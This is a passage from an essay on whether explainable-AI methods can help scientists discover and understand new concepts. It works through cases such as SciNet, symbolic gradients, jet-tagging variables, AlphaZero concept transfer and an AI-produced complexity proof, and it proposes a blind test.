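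SciNet received the angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth, and had to predict these angles in later weeks. It could update its latent numbers only by adding the same constants every week. SciNet came to store combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, although nobody had given it those angles.

This result, which looks like Copernicus's discovery, depended heavily on the restriction. In the simulation, both planets moved around the Sun in circles at constant speed, so Earth's angle around the Sun grew by about 6.9° a week and Mars's by about 3.7°. Seen from Earth, Mars speeds up, slows down and sometimes goes backwards. Adding a constant every week therefore works for the angles around the Sun but not for the angles in the sky. The designers knew what kind of simplicity to ask for, whereas Copernicus had to work out that putting the Sun in the middle would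 make things simpler.

Another of the study's results needed no known variable. A qubit is the quantum version of a bit, and describing a pure state of n qubits takes 2(2ⁿ − 1) real numbers, which is 2 for one qubit and 6 for two. The researchers trained SciNet to predict measurements on qubits, with different numbers of latent units. The errors fell as they added units, up to two units for one qubit and six units for two qubits. So a physicist who knew nothing of quantum theory could have discovered how many numbers describe such a system, but would still not know what the numbers mean.

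Iten and colleagues wrote that more complicated systems may lead to entirely new representations, and that "extracting human physical insight from such representations remains challenging".

### Searching for a formula

If nobody knows which variables to plot, a program can search for a formula instead. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, developed a way to do this for classifiers. The difficulty is that a classifier may rely on some simple quantity g(x) but distort it on the way to the output. Before the final step, the network computes f(x) = φ(g(x)), where φ is a function that nobody knows. But differentiating gives

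∇f = φ′(g) ∇g

so the gradients of f and g always lie along the same line. For example, g = x₁² + 2x₂² has the gradient (2, 4) at the point (1, 1), and g³ has the gradient (54, 108) there, which is 27 times as long but has the same direction. Wetzel's program ignores the length and searches for a short formula whose gradient has the same direction as the network's.

To test the method, Wetzel chose six rules, used each to sort 10,000 random points into two classes, and trained a network on each set. The program then produced these formulas, some of which Wetzel had to transform to make them comparable with the originals:

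| Rule that sorted the points | Formula recovered from the network |
|---|---|
| x₁² + 2x₂² > 1 | x₁² + 2x₂² |
| x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂² > 5 | x₁² + 2.81x₁x₂ + 1.97x₂² |
| x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) > 1 | x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) |
| exp(x₁ − x₂) − πx₃ > 1 | exp(x₁ − x₂) − 3.125x₃ |
| x₁ exp(−½(x₂² + x₃²)) > 0.2 | x₁ exp(−0.479(x₂² + x₃²)) |
| x₁x₂ / [(x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²] > 1 | x₁x₂ − [(x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²] |

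Wetzel counts four of these as having exactly the right form and two as very good approximations. That is impressive, but the approximations could mislead someone who didn't know the answer. The second rule, for example, is the product of two different quantities, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂, but the recovered formula is close to (x₁ + 1.4x₂)², the square of a single quantity. If the two factors had been physical properties, a scientist relying on the formula would have mistaken them for one.

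The last rule has the form of the law of gravity, a product divided by a squared distance, but the recovered formula subtracts instead of dividing. Both classify every point the same way because, when b is positive, a/b is greater than 1 exactly when a − b is greater than 0. A classifier's decisions therefore give no reason to prefer either one, but a physicist would want to know whether a force falls off with the square of the distance.

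In a further experiment, two products, x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, each separated the classes. A program that fitted a formula directly to the data returned x₁x₂, but Wetzel's method showed that the network relied on x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. So researchers can use the method to learn something about the network that they would not learn by fitting a formula to the data.

Wetzel's six rules were all short combinations of the operations the program was allowed to use. An unknown quantity may not have such a simple form. Wetzel says it is often easy to check whether a network has learned a concept that researchers already have in mind, but that discovering one without a list of hypotheses is "in general very hard".

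Wetzel adds that even a correct formula needs context. The equation λ = h/p is very simple, but it is useless to anyone who doesn't know that matter has a wavelength (λ), that p is its momentum, and that h is Planck's constant. The Rydberg formula similarly lacked context before Bohr.

### A seventh variable for jets

The collider study by Baldi and colleagues found a gap between a deep network's score and the score of physicists' own seven variables. In *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2020) found a variable that closes a similar gap.

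The problem concerned jets, narrow sprays of particles that can come from a fast-moving W boson or from an ordinary quark or gluon. Physicists had six variables for telling the two kinds of jet apart, but a network that processed images of the jets scored 0.0027 higher on the area under the ROC curve. The difference was small, but about nine times the statistical uncertainty.

The researchers compared classifiers by average decision ordering. This is the probability that two classifiers rank a randomly chosen W jet and a randomly chosen ordinary jet in the same order, whether or not that order is correct. It is 1 for classifiers that always agree and 0.5 for unrelated ones.

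They first collected the pairs that the network and the six variables ranked differently. Then they searched 7,545 candidate variables for the one that agreed best with the network on these disputed pairs. The candidates came from a family called energy flow polynomials, which combine the particles' shares of the jet's momentum, z, with the angles between them, θ. The winner was

Σ z_a² z_b² z_c² z_d² √(θ_ab θ_bc θ_ac θ_ad)

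where the sum runs over every choice of four parts of the jet. Squaring z gives more weight to energetic particles. The product is zero unless the particles travel in at least three directions, so the variable measures departures from the two-pronged jets that W bosons typically produce. Physicists had overlooked variables of this kind, and adding this one to the other six closed the gap.

This is more than recognition, because no physicist had proposed the variable for this task. The network also helped find it. In a related search that started from only two basic variables, using the network's decisions as a guide worked significantly better than using the true labels. But physicists had already devised the family of polynomials, and Faucett and colleagues say they know of no way to automate that step. Their search could even have missed some of the six variables physicists already used,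 because these are ratios of polynomials and the list contained no ratios.

It is also unclear whether the network relies on the winning variable. Three of the candidates compare as follows:

| Candidate's rank | Agreement with network on disputed pairs | Score when added to the six variables | Agreement with network on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the polynomial above | 0.6207 | 0.9528 | 0.9714 |
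| 3: number of particles in the jet | 0.6205 | 0.9525 | 0.9715 |
| 7,438: another polynomial | 0.5011 | 0.9506 | 0.9716 |

The number of particles works almost as well as the winning observable, but it suggests different physics. The winning observable is a better test for the two prongs of a W jet, whereas counting particles is a well-known way to tell quarks from gluons. Faucett and colleagues tentatively suggest that describing either the signal or the background more precisely can improve the classification.

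The last column, however, shows that adding the winner gave no better overall agreement with the network than adding a candidate near the bottom of the list. With either one, the two classifiers still disagreed on about 3% of pairs, and Faucett and colleagues acknowledge that some information is still not captured. So physicists gained a useful variable, but they have only weak evidence that it is the one the network had found.

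### When there is nothing to match

In all of these studies, people decided what the network should predict. When a network looks for anomalies instead, people have much less information for interpreting what it finds. In *Searching for New Physics with Deep Autoencoders*, Farina, Nakai and Shih (2018) used a network that compresses and then reconstructs collision data. The network learns to reconstruct collisions that are common in its training data, so a large reconstruction error suggests that a collision is unusual.

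To train such a network on ordinary collisions only, physicists would have to simulate them, and the network might learn quirks of the simulation. But Farina and colleagues found that the method still worked when the training data contained some anomalies, provided there weren't too many. This makes sense because if one collision in a thousand is anomalous, the loss depends almost entirely on the other 999. Physicists could therefore train the network on unsorted real data, and might find a particle that no theory had predicted.

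The test used simulated anomalies, so the researchers knew what the network should flag. In a real search, physicists could check which parts of each flagged collision the network reconstructed worst, or look for a polynomial that separates the flagged collisions from the rest, as Faucett and colleagues did. But they would have no true labels to check whether the polynomial was picking out new particles or the effects of a faulty detector.

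### Why a detector is not yet a concept

Suppose an XAI method isolated the part of a network that responds to a new quantity. Boge's account of functional concept proxies, the parts of a network that play some of the roles of a concept, helps explain what would still be missing.

He uses a fairly undemanding account of concepts, on which even some animals have them. It draws on experiments with Alex, a parrot that could say whether unfamiliar objects had the same colour or shape. On this account, having a concept of red requires being able to distinguish red from another colour, and to distinguish at least two properties of another kind that can be combined with colours, such as round and square. People can also extend a concept by connecting it to others. Biology students may begin a course knowing only that epigenetics sounds like genetics, and later connect it to diabetes or antibiotics.

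A network that classifies particle collisions may have a part that tracks a particle's mass, but nothing in the network connects mass to decay or to the idea of a particle. Finding this part gives physicists a way to detect mass, which they can turn into an explanation because they already know how mass relates to decay and to particles. If the part tracked a quantity that was new to them, they could detect it but would have to work out how it relates to other concepts themselves.

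Isolating the detector may also be difficult. Freiesleben (2023) concludes that networks may learn both human and non-human concepts, but that the evidence suggests individual units don't represent these concepts.

Boge's account suggests that forming the missing concept would be hard but not impossible. Faraday had to do something similar with lines of force. A working detector might speed up the process, since researchers could apply it to thousands of new cases and see when it responds. If it responded only to collisions with a certain total energy, for instance, they would have a first connection between the finding and a concept they already understand.

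In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) call a model interpretable if people can understand how it works, and explainable if they can connect that understanding to existing knowledge of the subject. They hold that a genuine discovery requires a high degree of both. Without the connection to existing knowledge, they write, a supposed discovery is only a list of numbers, fits and measurements without context.

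People can understand a finding that needs a new concept if they can connect part of it to what they already know. Bohr's rule about orbits was shocking, but physicists could understand it because they already knew about electrons, orbits and energy. Vinuesa and colleagues similarly argue that complicated explanations are acceptable as long as people can build them from simpler concepts. They give the example of Bessel functions, a family of functions that mathematicians named because they kept appearing in the solutions of certain equations.

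People often acquire a new concept by combining old ones. The hard case for XAI arises if a network relies on a quantity that nobody can define from existing concepts in a reasonable number of steps. Boge has not shown that networks rely on such quantities, but the known-answer tests can't rule this out.

### Cases in which nobody knew the answer

The knot theorem is still one of the best examples of a real discovery. Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, used attribution to pick out three of their network's inputs, but the scores did not show how to combine these into the slope. The mathematicians worked that out themselves and found that the slope has a geometric meaning. Each knot comes with a doughnut-shaped surface. If we leave one loop on this surface at right angles and go straight until we meet the loop again, the slope measures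 how far we have drifted along the loop.

The slope was a new concept, but a mathematician could define it in one line from quantities already in the data table. XAI narrowed the search to a few of those quantities, and it would have helped much less if the important ones had been missing.

In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, Wong and colleagues (2024) used neural networks to find a new group of antibiotics. They tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory to see which stopped the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* from growing and which were toxic to human cells. They trained networks on the results and used them to predict the same properties for about 12 million other compounds. For the promising compounds, a search program cut away parts of each molecule to find a smaller piece that the network still predicted would be active. The researchers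 grouped compounds by these pieces and tested 283 compounds. One group worked against drug-resistant bacteria, including in infected mice.

Here XAI helped scientists see what many promising compounds had in common, and laboratory tests showed that the group worked. This is stronger evidence than the caffeine study because the researchers did not already know the class. But understanding the finding required no new concept. Chemists have drawn molecules and compared their parts for well over a century, so they could understand it as soon as they saw it. The highlighted piece also did not explain how the drugs kill bacteria, and finding that out took further experiments.

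Astronomers have used a network much like SciNet to study halos, the clumps of dark matter that surround galaxies. Lucie-Smith, Peiris and Pontzen (2024), in *Explaining dark matter halo density profiles with neural networks*, trained it to compress simulated halos into a few numbers and predict how each halo's density changes with distance from its centre. They then measured the mutual information between these numbers and the halos' histories, which the network had never received. The number that described the outer part of a halo reflected how fast the halo had recently been gaining mass.

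That relation was new, but the researchers already had the concept of a halo's growth rate and chose to compare the network's numbers with it. If the number had reflected something nobody had thought to measure, they would have known only that one more number was needed, like the physicist who counts the parameters of a qubit. The relation was found in simulated halos, so researchers also need evidence that real halos behave the same way.

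The most direct attempt to teach people a machine's concepts comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself and plays better than any human. They looked for directions in the network's internal activity that distinguished the moves it chose from inferior ones. They kept a direction only if it was uncommon in human games and another copy of the network could learn it from examples. They gave four grandmasters puzzles based on these directions, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and then gave them new puzzles of the same kinds. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

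The grandmasters received no definition or name, so they had to work out the common idea from examples. If they succeeded, people can learn a concept from a network before anybody can put it into words, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of Boge. But four players are too few to rule out practice or luck as the explanation. It is also unclear how much of the idea each player could have explained afterwards. By Boge's standard, a grandmaster who had acquired the concept should be able to connect it to other concepts, for instance by saying when the idea fails or by using it in a different opening.

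Chess is also a favourable case because the grandmasters knew the rules perfectly, could see every piece, and could follow a line of moves to find out why it worked. Physicists, however, study anomalous collisions because they don't know all the laws of physics.

None of these discoveries required scientists to give up any of their background theory, but two required people to form a new idea, the slope in one case and a pattern of play in the other. The evidence therefore supports the moderate view that XAI can help people reach new concepts close to the ones they already have. It has very little bearing on changes as large as the one from classical physics to quantum theory.

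### Findings that arrive in words

In 2022 Boge was also pessimistic because the best networks of the time could not describe in words the concepts behind the features they had found. In 2024 he accepted that the problem would be milder if scientists could talk to an AI that had real concepts, since it could teach them those concepts. But he doubted that the language models of the day could do this, because their explanations might often be nonsense.

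Language models have since made much of this objection outdated, at least in mathematics. Computer scientists had long assumed that no program could solve two well-known problems much faster than certain limits. For 3SUM, which is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, the limit was about n² steps. For finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places, it was about n³. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (October 2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both assumptions by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal model at the AI company Anthropic produced the proof, which they simplified and strengthened.

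A computer can check a proof without anyone understanding it, and a student can follow one line by line without seeing why it works. Simplifying and strengthening a proof is harder, because it requires knowing which steps matter and what would happen if some of them changed. This is close to Beisbart's condition that people who understand an explanation can reason with it. So experts have understood a major finding that an AI made first. They could do so because it came as an argument in terms they already used.

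Language models have not solved the problem for science in general. In mathematics, the finding is the proof itself, so mathematicians who understand it don't need to know what happened inside the model that wrote it. But what AlphaFold or a collider network has found is in its weights, and a language model used to describe it would be one more XAI method. Its description could be fluent and wrong, so researchers would have to test its faithfulness by changing the network's inputs or units, as they would with a heatmap. The tools that Lindsey's team at Anthropic uses to translate a model's activity into text need the same tests.

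A language model might instead propose a theory of the data directly. Scientists could then test the theory like any other, and what an earlier network had learned would matter less. This seems to me the most promising way around Boge's problem, though it works only if people can understand the theory.

There is already some reason to worry that people won't try to understand such findings. STOC is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, the field of the 3SUM result. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC now requires authors to submit a video in which one of them explains the work.

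The rule is sensible, but a good talk is also weak evidence, because someone can rehearse an explanation. Better evidence would come from asking questions the author hadn't prepared for, such as which step fails if one assumption is dropped. The same questions would help test a scientist who says an AI has taught them a new concept.

### A test that withholds the concept

Researchers could keep the advantages of a known-answer test and avoid its main flaw by having people who don't know the answer interpret the network. One group of physicists would design a simulated world in which the forces depend on an invented quantity that appears in no textbook. They would train a network to predict what happens in that world and check that it does clearly better than any model built from standard variables. Other physicists, who haven't been told about the invented quantity, would then try to work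 out what the network had found.

These physicists should work in separate teams. Some teams would get only the data, some would also get to run the network on any input, and some would have the network and every available XAI method. Each team would have to define a quantity clearly enough for a stranger to calculate it. The judges would add that quantity to the standard variables and see whether the gap closes. They would also check whether the resulting model agrees with the network on the cases where the two differed before the quantity was added. The winning jet variable did only slightly better than chance on this second test.

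A formula could pass both checks without anyone understanding it, so the teams should also have to use their quantity in a new situation. The designers could change the world, perhaps by adding a third body or removing friction, and ask each team to predict the result without running the network. A team that had found a convenient formula without understanding it would probably fail, and so would one that had confused division with subtraction.

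If the teams with XAI succeeded much more often than the others, Boge's worry would look exaggerated. If the teams that could only run the network did just as well, Duede would be right that scientists can often do without looking inside the network. If nearly every team failed even though the network still predicted well, that would show the gap between discovery and understanding that Boge describes.

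One weakness is that people would have invented the quantity, so it could not be beyond human understanding. The final round would therefore have to use real data, such as collisions in which a network keeps an advantage that no known variable explains. Nobody would know the answer, so the judges would have to check whether a team's new concept correctly predicts the result of an experiment that existing theories get wrong. They would also have to wait, because a new concept can take decades to develop and failure within a year would show very little.
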